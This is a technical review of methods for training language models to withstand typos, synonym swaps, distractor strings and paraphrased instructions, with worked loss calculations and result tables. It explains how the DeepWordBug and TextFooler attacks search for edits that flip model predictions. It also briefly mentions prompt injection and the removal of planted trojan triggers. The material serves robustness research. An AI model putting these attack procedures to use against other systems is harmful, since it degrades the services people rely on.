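# Training language models to withstand noisy instructions: noise-specific defences, paraphrase-only training, and transfer to unseen perturbations

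## How instructions vary and how robustness to them is measured

Robustness to instructions is a language model's ability to keep doing a task correctly when the wording of a request changes but its meaning does not. People misspell words, choose near-synonyms, paste in stray characters, or phrase the whole request differently, and any of these can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Developers train against this in two broad ways. Noise-specific training adds examples of the errors they expect. Paraphrase-only training, which Yan, Wang and colleagues proposed in *Contrastive Instruction Tuning* (2024), adds only fluent rewordings of instructions, in the hope that the benefit carries over to typos and other noise.

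An instruction is the text that tells the model what to do with an input. If a prompt asks the model to label a film review positive or negative, the request is the instruction and the review is the input. Zhu, Wang and colleagues pointed out in *PromptRobust* (2023) that one instruction usually serves a whole dataset, so a damaged instruction can spoil the answers to every input that follows it, rather than the one answer a damaged input would spoil.

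### Instruction tuning, tokens and hidden representations

A language model is first trained to predict the next piece of text. Instruction tuning then trains it on many tasks, each with a description in plain words, some inputs and the correct outputs, so that it can attempt a new task from its description alone. Super-NaturalInstructions, the training collection that Gu, Zhao and colleagues used in *Robustness of Learning from Task Instructions* (2022), covers 1,616 tasks. They noted that most such collections supply only one instruction for each pair of input and output, so the model gets little practice with different wordings of the same request.

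Before a language model processes text, software cuts it into tokens, which are often whole common words and otherwise fragments of words. A typo that a reader barely notices can break a familiar word into several rare fragments, so the model receives quite a different sequence. *perturber* (Tran, 2026), a catalogue of 68 text edits, lists multiple-choice questions on which a doubled space alone changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

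A language model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that successive layers update. These intermediate vectors are called hidden representations, and the distance between two of them roughly indicates how differently the model treats two texts. In *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models* (2023), Sun, Shaib and Wallace measured the distance between newly worded instructions and the nearest wording in the training data. Accuracy fell less on the benchmark where that distance was smaller. Representation alignment trains the model to reduce the distance between the vectors for two versions of an instruction.

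### One instruction in five versions

The first three rows below come from *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions* (Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues, 2025). The random string and the paraphrase come from Zhu and colleagues' materials for the same task.

| Level | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Clean | Evaluate the sentiment of the given text and classify it as 'positive' or 'negative': |
| Character (typo) | Evaluane the sentiment of the given text and clahsify it as 'positive' or 'negative': |
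| Word (word substitution) | Estimating the emotion of the given text and classify it as 'positive' or 'negative': |
| Sentence (distractor text) | Evaluate the sentiment of the given text and classify it as 'positive' or 'negative': LKF0FZxMZ4 |
| Semantic (paraphrase) | Analyze the tone of this statement and respond with either 'positive' or 'negative' |

The typos come from DeepWordBug, a program described in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018). It first ranks the words in a text by importance, for example by replacing each word in turn with a placeholder for "unknown word" and recording how much the model's output score changes. It then changes a character or two in the top-ranked words by swapping neighbours, substituting, deleting or inserting, so that "Team" becomes "Taem", "Texm", "Tem" or "Tezam".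 Many classifiers of the time looked words up in a fixed dictionary, so they treated any misspelling as an unknown word. Models that can break an unknown word into fragments lose less information, though the fragments may still be unfamiliar.

TextFooler, from *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019), makes the word substitutions. It ranks words by how much deleting each one affects the model's prediction. Starting with the most important word, it collects up to 50 close neighbours from word vectors built for finding synonyms. It discards candidates that have a different part of speech or that change the sentence's meaning too much, as measured by a separate similarity model. If any remaining candidates change the prediction, it uses one of them. Otherwise, it uses the one that lowers the model's confidence most and moves to the next word in the ranking.

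The random strings are adapted from CheckList, a set of behavioural tests that Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues presented in *Beyond Accuracy* (2020). CheckList's invariance tests make changes that should not affect the answer and count how often it changes. One of these tests added random web addresses and user handles to tweets about airlines, and three commercial sentiment services failed on between 9.6 and 24.8 per cent of the cases. Zhu and colleagues applied the idea to instructions by generating 50 random strings of ten letters and digits and appending them. They also tried appending empty phrases such as "and true is true", a technique from an older test called StressTest.

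To create the paraphrases, GPT-4 wrote ten versions of an English prompt in each of six languages, including Chinese, Arabic and Korean, and Google's translator turned them back into English. The resulting prompts make the same request but keep some phrasing from the other language.

Zhu and colleagues combined the four levels in one benchmark, with 4,788 altered prompts over eight tasks and 13 datasets. It was first released as PromptBench, and Yan and colleagues use that name for it, but *PromptBench* (2023) is also the title of a general software library for evaluating language models. Word substitution did the most harm to the models of 2023. Two word-substitution tools, TextFooler and BertAttack, reduced performance by an average of 31 and 33 per cent relative to clean prompts. The two typo tools reduced it by 21 and 17 per cent, paraphrases by 22 per cent, and appended text by only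 11 or 12 per cent.

Those figures assume that the altered instruction still asks for the same thing, which is not always true. When Zhu and colleagues had five people compare 100 altered prompts with their originals, the judges accepted at least 85 per cent. One rejected prompt was a sentiment instruction that told the model to "pause between" positive and negative instead of choosing. One of the study's TextFooler examples turns "calculate the answer" into "calculate the address". A wrong response to such a prompt does not clearly show a lack of robustness, so part of the large word-level loss may come from the tool changing the task. Tran used a second language model to judge whether edits kept the meaning, and found that layout changes always did and word-level edits did 74 per cent of the time. The check covered six source texts, so the percentages are only indicative. Tran's warning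 that two studies may mean different edits by "typos" is probably more useful in practice, because their numbers may then not be comparable.

### Accuracy drop and performance drop rate

Two measures are in common use. Write A for accuracy:

- Accuracy drop = A(clean) − A(perturbed)
- Performance drop rate = 1 − A(perturbed) / A(clean)

The accuracy drop is measured in percentage points. The performance drop rate, which Zhu and colleagues introduced to compare tasks with different scoring scales, is the share of its performance on clean instructions that a model loses when noise is added. It is negative when noise improves performance.

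In *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation* (2026), GPT-5.2 scored 0.784 on clean prompts from IFEval, a test of instructions that a program can check by rule, and 0.529 under severe typos. The accuracy drop is 0.784 − 0.529 = 0.255, or 25.5 points. The performance drop rate is 1 − 0.529/0.784 = 0.325, or about a third of the clean score.

The same drop in points can give very different rates. Ten points lost from 90 is a rate of 0.11, and ten lost from 50 is 0.20. Neither measure allows for guessing. On a two-way choice with balanced labels, random guessing scores 50 per cent, so a model that falls from 60 to 50 has lost all its accuracy above chance, yet its rate is only 0.17. A model that already guesses on clean text has no accuracy above chance to lose, so it will look robust. For this reason, *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot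 Intent Classification* (2026), a comparison of 41 models, concentrates on the 28 with clean accuracy above 0.3. High clean accuracy doesn't guarantee robustness. The best of those models on clean text lost nearly nine times as much to typos as a closely related model.

Rising accuracy on noisy instructions can also be misleading. Yan and colleagues further tuned Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned model, using the standard training objective without representation alignment. They measured its accuracy on ten language-understanding datasets before and after this tuning. The drops and rates here are calculated from their average accuracies.

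| Noise | Alpaca | Clean accuracy (%) | Noisy accuracy (%) | Accuracy drop (points) | Performance drop rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | before | 52.0 | 50.4 | 1.6 | 0.03 |
| Random string | after | 69.2 | 65.8 | 3.4 | 0.05 |
| Typos | before | 52.0 | 46.3 | 5.7 | 0.11 |
| Typos | after | 69.2 | 65.6 | 3.6 | 0.05 |

Training raised accuracy by 15.4 points on instructions with random strings and by 17.2 points on clean instructions. The model had become better at the tasks, but random strings now lowered its accuracy by more than twice as much as before. With typos, the gap between clean and noisy accuracy narrowed. Someone choosing a model to deploy may reasonably care only about noisy accuracy, but testing whether training taught resistance to noise requires measuring the drop from clean to noisy accuracy. A small drop is not reliable evidence of resistance if the model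 scores close to chance.

An average can also hide changes that cancel out. Tran swapped confusable words such as "their" and "there" and found almost no net change in accuracy on any model, although around fifty answers changed on each, some from correct to wrong and others from wrong to correct by accident. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) still found drops of several points in the largest models it tested. It reports the worst drop within each group of perturbations and the range from best to worst, which at least keeps the mean from hiding a bad case.

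### What "unseen" can mean

Papers on this subject often say that a model generalises to unseen instructions. "Unseen" can mean that the wording, the kind of noise or the task is new, and success with one kind of new instruction does not imply success with the others.

Unseen wording is fluent, undamaged phrasing that did not occur in training. To test its effect, Sun and colleagues had 36 graduate students in language processing write 319 new instructions for benchmark tasks. Five models scored between 2.2 and 5.6 points lower overall on these instructions than on phrasings from their training data. In a follow-up on the largest Flan-T5 model, a familiar instruction for the wrong task produced better results on average than a correct instruction in new words. Much of the models' apparent instruction following may therefore be recognition of familiar phrasing.

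A kind of noise is unseen if the robustness training left it out, as when developers train a model on typos and then test it on random strings. The dispute between noise-specific and paraphrase-only training is mainly about how well each prepares a model for unseen noise.

With an unseen task, the model has never practised the job at all. Gu and colleagues trained T5 models on most of Super-NaturalInstructions and tested them on held-out tasks with damaged descriptions. On judging whether a question is answerable, the 3-billion-parameter model scored as follows:

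| Task description | Description alone | With two worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 49.8 | 63.6 |
| Stop words deleted | 44.2 | 63.2 |
| Words shuffled | 20.1 | 59.4 |
| Taken from another task | 2.4 | 53.3 |

A description of the wrong task with two examples beat the correct description without examples. The examples convey the task, so a robustness test that includes them reveals little about how well the model copes with the instruction. This also limits Gu and colleagues' finding that hand-written paraphrases of 23 tasks made little difference in most categories, because those prompts included examples. When they moved to a dataset of short prompts without examples, many scores fell close to zero, but the prompt style and tasks also changed, so the cause is unclear.

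Yan and colleagues define unseen instructions as wordings absent from the tuning data, and they test them on tasks the model was trained on. Their typos, word substitutions and random strings are also unseen kinds of noise, since they trained only on paraphrases. They reasonably argue that testing on new tasks would make the results harder to interpret, but their experiment therefore cannot support a claim about new tasks. *Evaluating the Robustness to Instructions of Large Language Models* (2023) proposes to avoid this problem by giving the model seen and unseen tasks on the same input examples, so that only the task differs.

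### Accidental and adversarial noise

DeepWordBug and TextFooler were designed as attacks that query a model repeatedly and keep the edits that reduce its performance. Zhu and colleagues use them to imitate ordinary users' slips, though they still call the results adversarial prompts. Users' typos fall on words more or less at random, whereas these searches target the words that matter most. Agrawal and colleagues' search explicitly maximises the loss of performance and excludes only stop words and the class labels from its edits. Gu and colleagues object that such worst cases seldom occur in real use. A drop under searched noise is therefore better read as a pessimistic estimate of the effect of everyday typing errors.

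The search also fits its noise to one model. When Zhu and colleagues gave T5-large TextFooler prompts that had worked against ChatGPT, its performance fell by 4 per cent. Attacks aimed at T5-large itself lowered its performance by 13 per cent on average across all seven tools. Noise found against the original model may therefore be less effective against the retrained one, so running the search again on the retrained model is a harder test of a defence.

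Prompt injection, in which the added text contains its own instruction, is a separate problem. Tran's catalogue excludes hidden commands from robustness testing because they change the task. The model has to decide which of two instructions to obey, whereas with a random string it only has to keep following the original one.

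## The case for assuming nothing about the noise

Developers who train a model on typos are betting that typos are what users will send. Yan and colleagues prefer not to place such a bet, and they defend training on paraphrases alone in two sentences while describing their data. With its steps written out, the argument is:

1. Developers cannot know which kinds of noise a deployed model will meet.
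2. Training on listed kinds of noise protects the model against those kinds only.
3. Training on paraphrases also protects it against other kinds.
4. Paraphrase-only training is therefore preferable.

Yan and colleagues explicitly state the uncertainty and their preference for a method that generalises. They only imply the claim about lists, and their experiment tests the claim about paraphrases.

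Research on harmful behaviour offers a more general version of the claim about lists. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, point out that nobody can search through all the inputs that might make a model misbehave. Developers often use adversarial training, which trains the model on attacks they have already found, but this tends to work poorly against other kinds of attack. The parallel with ordinary noise is imperfect because people typing instructions are not looking for gaps in the developer's list, as attackers are, and developers can study how people type. The claim about lists therefore needs separate evidence for noisy instructions.

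The best reason for training on paraphrases rather than another single kind of noise is that every harmless perturbation leaves the requested task the same. Suppose a model's answer depended on an instruction only through its meaning, so that f(I, x) = g(m(I), x), where I is the instruction, x is the input and m(I) is the task that I requests. A perturbation t that preserves the task has m(t(I)) = m(I), and so f(t(I), x) = f(I, x). The answer would stay the same under every such perturbation, including those that no developer had thought of. Paraphrases seem well suited to teaching a model this behaviour because they can change most of the words at once while preserving the meaning.

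The argument is weakest in assuming that a model trained only on paraphrases learns to act on meaning. Training can only teach the model to treat the paired wordings in its data alike, and it might do this by memorising those pairs. Even a model that acts on meaning must first recover the meaning from the text. Paraphrases use ordinary words in grammatical order, so they give no practice in reading "clahsify" as "classify" or in skipping a random string. The argument works best if the model already learned those skills from the misspellings and clutter in its original training text and only needs to connect them to the task.

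### Building the training pairs

Yan and colleagues' method, Contrastive Instruction Tuning (CoIN), uses data from FLAN. Wei, Bosma and colleagues made this collection in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021) by rewriting 62 existing datasets as instructions. For each dataset, they wrote ten templates by hand, each a fixed wording with gaps for the input.

Yan and colleagues chose 25 FLAN datasets whose questions have definite answers, such as "yes" or "no". They collected 52,002 entries, taking them from each dataset in turn so that each had an equal chance of contributing. Most datasets supplied nearly 2,700 entries, but one reading-comprehension dataset supplied only 30. About 43 per cent of the entries are about how two sentences are logically related, and another 21 per cent are about whether two sentences mean the same thing.

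Each entry has an instruction, an input and a correct output. The method gives it two companions, as in this invented example:

| Role | Instruction | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Is the following sentence grammatical? | The cat slept on the mat. | yes |
| Positive | Decide whether this is correct English. | The cat slept on the mat. | yes |
| Hard negative | Is the following sentence grammatical? | The cat sleep on mat the. | no |

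The positive example uses another of the dataset's ten templates, picked at random, and training pulls its vector towards the original's. The negative example keeps the instruction but has a different input and output, and training pushes its vector away from the original's. Without negative examples, a model could satisfy the alignment objective by giving every text the same vector.

Yan and colleagues found that when they used instructions for unrelated tasks as negatives, the contrastive loss fell quickly but robustness hardly improved. Models already give different tasks dissimilar vectors, so training them to separate those vectors further teaches them little. Keeping the instruction fixed makes the problem harder, because a model that matches identical wording now picks the wrong partner.

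The vector is the hidden state at the last token of the whole sequence, including the output. Yan and colleagues also tried averaging over tokens and taking the maximum, but the last token worked better. Because the vector covers the whole sequence, a model could bring an original and its positive together by encoding only the input and output, which the two share, and dropping the instruction. The hard negatives would not prevent this, since they differ from the original in exactly those two parts.

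A second training objective, described below, does make the model use the instruction to work out the task. Even this objective may have a weak effect on familiar tasks, because the model can largely infer the task from two sentences labelled "premise" and "hypothesis". A model that relied less on its instructions would withstand typos in them without having learned to understand misspelled text. Testing the model on two different tasks with the same inputs would help to distinguish this reduced reliance from real understanding of the instructions.

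### The contrastive loss

Training adjusts the model to reduce a loss, a number that is high when the model does badly. The contrastive loss compares vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Write p for the similarity between the original and its positive, n for the similarity between the original and a negative, and τ for a constant called the temperature:

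- Contrastive loss = −log [ e^(p/τ) / ( e^(p/τ) + Σ e^(n/τ) ) ]

The sum runs over all the negatives in the batch, the group of entries the model processes together. The fraction is the positive's share of the total, so the loss approaches zero as the positive increasingly outweighs the negatives.

If two negatives have similarities of 0.6 and 0.5, dividing by the paper's temperature of 0.05 gives exponents of 12 and 10. If the positive is at 0.8, its exponent is 16 and its share is e^16 / (e^16 + e^12 + e^10), or about 0.98. The loss is −log 0.98, about 0.02. If the positive is at 0.6 instead, it ties with the closer negative, so its share falls to 0.47 and the loss rises to 0.76.

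| Similarity of the positive | Loss with negatives at 0.6 and 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.003 |
| 0.8 | 0.02 |
| 0.7 | 0.14 |
| 0.6 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 2.24 |

The low temperature makes the loss sensitive to these small differences. At a temperature of 1, raising the positive's similarity from 0.6 to 0.8 would lower the loss only from 1.07 to 0.94.

The table also shows that once the positive leads the nearest negative by 0.2, bringing it closer to the original barely reduces the loss. Training therefore makes a paraphrase closer to the original than the negatives are, which is a weaker condition than giving both wordings the same vector. A model can still be somewhat sensitive to wording when its contrastive loss is very low.

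### The generation loss and the disputed weight

A model trained only to arrange vectors could lose its ability to answer. Yan and colleagues therefore keep the standard loss of instruction tuning, averaged over the tokens of the correct output:

- Generation loss = average of −log(probability the model gives to each correct token)

For a one-token answer, a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69. The loss applies to every entry in the batch, so the model is also trained to answer the paraphrased instructions in the ordinary way. In the main comparison, CoIN scores an average of 2.5 points higher than a control model trained on the same data with this loss alone. This isolates the effect of the contrastive loss but does not compare paraphrases with any other kind of training noise.

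The two losses combine as follows:

- Total loss = generation loss + w × contrastive loss
- w = max(λ, generation loss / contrastive loss), with λ = 1,000

Multiplying the contrastive loss by the ratio makes the two terms equal in size. If the generation loss is 0.5 and the contrastive loss is 0.02, the ratio is 25, and 25 × 0.02 is 0.5. Training treats the ratio as a fixed number at each step, so the model cannot lower its total loss by changing the ratio.

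The printed formula conflicts with the explanation beside it. Yan and colleagues call λ the upper bound of the weight, and they introduce it because too much emphasis on the contrastive loss harms the model's ability to generate answers. But the larger of λ and the ratio is never less than λ, so "max" makes λ a lower bound, and an upper bound needs "min". In the example above, "min" gives a weight of 25, whereas the printed "max" gives 1,000 and raises the contrastive term to 20, forty times the generation loss.

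The paper's tests of different λ values suggest that the method actually used an upper bound. With λ = 1, the printed formula would make the contrastive term at least as large as the generation loss, so it should have a strong influence. But the paper reports that the term had little effect at small values of λ. At λ = 1, accuracy on typos, word substitutions and random strings was within half a point of the control's. With λ at 100 million, the printed formula would multiply the contrastive loss by at least that much, which should severely damage the model's performance. Yet accuracy on typos was only modestly lower, at 65.0 per cent against 69.4 at λ = 1,000. "Max" is therefore probably a misprint for "min", and it would be worth checking the released code before reimplementing the method.

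Yan and colleagues used the same tests to choose a training setting, so their method does not entirely avoid assumptions about the noise. They chose λ = 1,000 by comparing accuracy on clean, misspelt, word-substituted, distracted and paraphrased instructions, and reported the figures for that value as their main results. The training data contained no typos, but performance on typos helped to determine the setting. This probably gave only a small advantage, because accuracy on typos varied by less than a point between λ = 100 and λ = 10,000, and accuracy on word substitutions by 1.6 points.

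Apart from the extra loss, the training is modest. It starts from Alpaca, uses batches of 64 and texts cut off at 256 tokens, and runs on two workstation graphics cards.

### Aligning the answers to reworded instructions

Sun and colleagues had already tried alignment on paraphrases in 2023. They had found that models did worse on instructions worded less like their training data, so they tried to make equivalent instructions produce similar predictions. They used GPT-4 to paraphrase the instructions of about a thousand examples from each of two instruction-tuning collections. The model being trained then received the same input with the original instruction and with its paraphrases, and training penalised differences between its predictions.

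They measured the differences by KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions match. Suppose a model gives options A and B probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 under the original instruction, and 0.6 and 0.4 under a paraphrase. The divergence is 0.6 × log(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × log(0.4/0.1), or about 0.31. Their total loss is:

- Total loss = (1 − λ) × generation loss + λ × KL divergence

Here λ is a mixing weight, unrelated to the bound in CoIN. The divergence is averaged over the paraphrases and summed over the answer's tokens.

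Sun and colleagues' method acts on the model's choice of answer more directly than CoIN does, because it aligns the probabilities from which the answer comes. CoIN aligns a vector that the model computes after it has received the correct answer, so any benefit to answering must come through the weights that all positions share.

They also left the original model unchanged and trained only a soft prompt, a short sequence of adjustable vectors placed before the instruction as if they were extra words. To find out which part of the method mattered, they compared soft-prompt training with retraining all the model's weights, each with and without the KL term. The scores below are for newly written instructions on BIG-Bench Lite, a set of varied tasks.

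| Training on paraphrases | Flan-T5 (3 billion parameters) | Alpaca (7 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9 | 42.9 |
| All weights | 42.3 | 42.1 |
| All weights, with KL term | 43.1 | 42.8 |
| Soft prompt | 52.1 | 43.0 |
| Soft prompt, with KL term | 53.7 | 46.6 |

Only the last combination helped noticeably. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, it added 0.4 points to Flan-T5's score and 2.1 to Alpaca's on new wordings. Sun and colleagues describe the gains as consistent but modest.

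These results suggest that exposure to paraphrases is not enough by itself. With the soft prompt, paraphrases made almost no difference without the KL term. The large losses from retraining Flan-T5 are weaker evidence about paraphrases, because its score on familiar wordings also fell, by nearly eight points. That looks like general damage from retraining a whole model on a small sample, whereas Yan and colleagues had roughly fifty times as many entries.

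The evidence that closer vectors cause the improvement is thin. The link Sun and colleagues originally found between distance and lost accuracy was weak (p = 0.08). After alignment, the task group with the largest accuracy gain (4.2 per cent) also had the largest drop in distance between new and familiar wordings, from 30.1 to 27.9. But there were only four groups, and in one of them accuracy improved even though the distance grew slightly. Their tests covered instructions reworded by people, not typos or distractor text, so they support using alignment to handle new phrasing but don't show whether it helps with other kinds of noise.

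### Perturbing hidden states instead of listing prompts

Both methods described so far need a supply of paraphrases, which may not include the ones that cause the most trouble. *Same Question, Different Words* (Fu and Barez, 2025) proposes latent adversarial paraphrasing, which requires no written paraphrases. The method changes the model's hidden representations during training and teaches the model to answer correctly despite the change.

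The idea comes from latent adversarial training, which Casper and colleagues proposed to guard against unforeseen failures. They reasoned that a model's internal representations are more compressed and abstract than its inputs, so disturbing them during training might protect against failures for which nobody has an example. They used the method to remove trojans, which are hidden triggers planted in a model, and to defend against classes of attack held out of training. This approach is more fully noise-agnostic than Yan and colleagues', because the defender doesn't specify any altered inputs.

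Fu and Barez first looked for a sign that a paraphrase would lower the quality of a model's response. They gave Llama-2-13b-chat 100 user queries, each with ten paraphrases, and scored the responses with a separate model trained to judge quality. They measured the distance between prompts using the hidden state of the last token after layer 20 of 40. On average, the worst paraphrase of a query was further from the original than two paraphrases of that query were from each other. Its distance from the original also correlated loosely with the loss of quality, with a rank correlation of 0.36. The comparison of distances is imperfect because GPT-4 wrote the paraphrases, so they may resemble one another in style and all lie some way from the original.

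Training then alternates between two steps. Let δ be the change added to the hidden state, J(δ) the generation loss with that change, and J(0) the loss without it.

- Inner step: with the model fixed, make δ as large as possible while |J(δ) − J(0)| ≤ ε.
- Outer step: with δ fixed, adjust the model to reduce J(δ).

The limit ε on the rise in loss is a proxy for preserved meaning. Fu and Barez assume that a faithful paraphrase seldom raises the loss by much, so a change that raises it sharply has probably altered the request. A penalty enforces the limit, growing while δ raises the loss by more than ε and shrinking once it no longer does. Ordinary latent adversarial training does the reverse, fixing the size of the change and searching for the one that raises the loss most.

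The design is meant to prepare the model for paraphrases that make it perform badly, but the limit allows only changes that barely affect its loss. The hidden changes may therefore not resemble the paraphrases that hurt performance most. The limit still seems to serve some purpose, since removing it made results worse.

The tests used the same 100 queries, except that the Llama-2-13b test covered only 40. A judge model compared each response with GPT-4's answer to the original query, and these comparisons give the win rate. The worst-case figure uses the lowest-scoring wording of each query.

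| Model | Win rate (%) | Ordinary fine-tuning | With 10,000 added paraphrases | Latent adversarial paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8b | average | 15.39 | 13.75 | 15.48 |
| Llama-3-8b | worst case | 1.44 | 1.77 | 1.99 |
| Mistral-7b | average | 12.62 | 12.38 | 14.05 |
| Mistral-7b | worst case | 0.01 | 1.64 | 1.59 |
| Llama-2-13b | average | 13.24 | 13.34 | 14.08 |
| Llama-2-13b | worst case | 0.04 | 2.50 | 4.01 |

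Every score improved on ordinary fine-tuning, but the individual differences are hard to trust. In a separate experiment with Llama-3-8b, Fu and Barez report an average of 17.94 and a worst case of 4.98 for the same method on the same benchmark. These scores differ from those in the table by two and a half to three points, which is more than all but one of the table's gains. Adding written paraphrases to the data did little to improve the average win rate, which agrees with what Sun and colleagues found when they left out the KL term.

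Latent adversarial paraphrasing does not rely on a list of noise types, but its published tests contain only paraphrases. They do not test whether perturbing one hidden layer also prepares a model for broken tokens or a pasted string.

### Paraphrasing as an assumption about noise

A critic can fairly say that paraphrase-only training does assume something about the noise, either that instructions will vary in fluent wording or that training on such variation carries over to every other kind. On this view, it is noise-specific training for a single type of noise.

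The training data strengthen the objection. Yan and colleagues describe their augmented dataset as 52,000 entries with 104,000 instructions, but those instructions come from at most 250 templates, ten for each of 25 datasets. Ten templates can form 45 pairs, so the model sees at most 1,125 distinct pairs of wordings across all the datasets, repeated with different inputs. Up to three of the templates Wei and colleagues included for each dataset reverse the task, for example by asking for a film review instead of a judgement of one. These templates change the input and output, so they cannot serve as paraphrases of the original instruction.

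Wei and colleagues also found little benefit from extra templates. They wrote ten per dataset to keep their model from relying too much on any one wording, but performance on unseen tasks was almost the same with one, four or ten, and the small benefit disappeared when they used four datasets for each type of task. They suggest that a model as large as theirs, with 137 billion parameters, may not easily overfit to a single task. The result makes it less likely that template switching on its own makes a model generally insensitive to wording. It does not show that CoIN's template pairs are useless, because it concerns new tasks and ordinary training without an alignment loss.

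The defence of paraphrase-only training has to be that paraphrasing is a broader assumption than the alternatives. A typo or synonym changes one word, while a second template may change the vocabulary, the sentence structure and the position of the input all at once. We might expect a model that handles the larger change to handle the smaller one. But a typo can introduce word fragments that no template contains, and distractor text requires the model to ignore words, which no template teaches. CoIN still gained accuracy on typos, word substitutions and random strings, so its narrow training data did not prevent all transfer.

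Yan and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and suggest trying other changes that preserve meaning. Their method would allow this, because its formal definition requires only that the positive be an altered version of the instruction with the same meaning, and the contrastive loss works the same way whatever the alteration is. A developer could keep the loss and use misspelt instructions as the positives, which would turn CoIN into noise-specific training with representation alignment. A developer can therefore accept the case for aligning representations without accepting the case for training on paraphrases alone.

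## The case for training on the noise that is expected

Developers can foresee the common kinds of noise, though not every kind. The argument for noise-specific training is that users' errors mostly fall into a few familiar types, that a short program can imitate those types, and that a model trained on them will handle them better. The benefit doesn't have to transfer to other kinds of noise. If most of the noise a system receives is typos, training on typos is useful even if it does nothing for random strings.

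Yan and colleagues' worry about incomplete lists of noise types is also less serious when the list is long. Mixed-noise training, which covers several types at once, is less likely to omit one that matters, and developers can add others they find in users' requests. They can also add paraphrases, so defenders of paraphrase-only training have to explain why leaving out typos is an advantage.

### Simulating typing errors

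Typos suit this approach best. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, built a typo generator that replaces, inserts, deletes and swaps characters. It favours longer words and later positions within a word, where people make more mistakes. It replaces characters with ones from neighbouring keys, and swaps letters only if different hands type them. Participants judged an average of 10 of 15 English sentences natural when the typos came from this generator, compared with 4.8 when the errors ignored the keyboard layout. Arabic was the only language in which keyboard-based errors did not seem more natural.

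These typos lowered the performance of 18 open models. On Belebele, a reading test, the scores of the instruction-tuned Qwen models fell from just over 50 to about 45 with one typo for every ten words. The typos were in the questions and passages, not in the instructions, so the results are only indirect evidence of how typos in instructions would affect models.

The models performed better with realistic typos than with random ones. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this may be because the original training text contained similar mistakes. If so, exposure to typos does help, but models have already had some exposure to common ones and may gain less from further training on them.

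### Noise as regularisation

Noisy training might also improve a model's performance on clean text. Regularisation is any change to training that discourages a model from fitting its examples too closely, and Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, proved that random noise can have this effect. He considered a network with numeric inputs x and outputs y. The noise is small, averages zero, and has the same variance η² in every input, with no correlation between inputs. Training on the noisy inputs then amounts to minimising:

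- Ordinary error + η² × R
- R = ½ × the average over the data of Σ (∂y/∂x)²

The sum covers every pair of input and output. Each derivative measures how sharply an output changes when an input changes slightly, so the extra term penalises sensitivity to small input changes.

The simplest case is a model y = wx with squared error. Averaging over the noise adds exactly ½η²w² to the error. With η² = 0.04, this adds 0.18 for a slope of 3 and 0.02 for a slope of 1, so training leads to the flatter line unless the steeper one fits the data noticeably better.

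Bishop's proof does not carry over directly to instructions, because a typo can replace one token with several unfamiliar ones, which is not a small change, and deleting words does not average out to zero. Even in Bishop's setting, the noise penalises sensitivity only to the inputs that receive it, so a model trained with noise on one input could remain just as sensitive to the others. Regularisation therefore supports training on a broad mixture of noise more than on a single kind, and it does not guarantee resistance to noise outside the mixture.

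Experiments on language models offer modest support for a regularising effect. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) compares three models after corrupting 20, 30 or 40 per cent of their training data. With typos in the inputs, sentiment scores stayed within half a point of those after clean training. On question answering, Qwen2's score rose from 68.0 to 69.6–70.0 with typos and to 70.5–70.7 with grammatical errors. By contrast, wrong answers in 40 per cent of the training data cut Qwen2's sentiment accuracy from 94.4 to 57.7.

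Some of the apparent benefits may be due to chance. GPT-2's question-answering score fell slightly with 20 and 30 per cent typos, then rose by 8.5 points at 40 per cent, a pattern that theories of regularisation don't predict.

### Noisy instructions in general-purpose tuning

The most direct test of mixed-noise training on instructions comes from Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025), in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*. They tuned four models that had not yet had instruction tuning: Qwen-2.5 with 7 and 72 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1 with 8 and 70 billion. The data combined three instruction collections, 122,806 examples in all. In separate runs they altered none, a quarter, half, three-quarters or all of the instructions, sharing the altered ones equally among six methods:

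- deleting stop words such as "the" and "of"
- shuffling a quarter of the words
- deleting a quarter of the words at random
- replacing a quarter of the words with guesses from BERT, an older language model
- inserting BERT's guesses at random positions, about one for every four words
- misspelling a quarter of the words

They altered the test prompts in the same six ways and the same five proportions. The table compares models trained only on clean instructions with models trained only on altered ones, with every test prompt altered. MMLU covers 57 school and professional subjects, and BBH is a set of 23 difficult reasoning tasks on which the models wrote out their reasoning. The accuracy drops are calculated from the reported scores.

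| Test | Model | Noisy accuracy, clean training | Noisy accuracy, noisy training | Accuracy drop, clean training | Accuracy drop, noisy training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Qwen 7B | 68.9 | 69.2 | 5.4 | 5.1 |
| MMLU | Llama 8B | 60.7 | 61.2 | 5.1 | 4.8 |
| MMLU | Llama 70B | 71.4 | 72.8 | 6.7 | 5.8 |
| MMLU | Qwen 72B | 80.5 | 80.6 | 5.3 | 5.2 |
| BBH | Qwen 7B | 50.6 | 53.8 | 16.2 | 12.8 |
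| BBH | Llama 8B | 56.5 | 56.8 | 6.5 | 9.4 |
| BBH | Llama 70B | 70.1 | 70.8 | 11.7 | 10.9 |
| BBH | Qwen 72B | 70.8 | 70.8 | 13.0 | 12.8 |

Most of the gains are under a point. Llama 70B's is the most convincing, because the model also gained 1.2 points on MMLU without worked examples and 1.7 on BBH without written reasoning. Part of its improvement was general, since its score on clean MMLU prompts rose from 78.1 to 78.6. The other 0.9 points or so of its 1.4-point gain on noisy prompts came from noise lowering its accuracy less.

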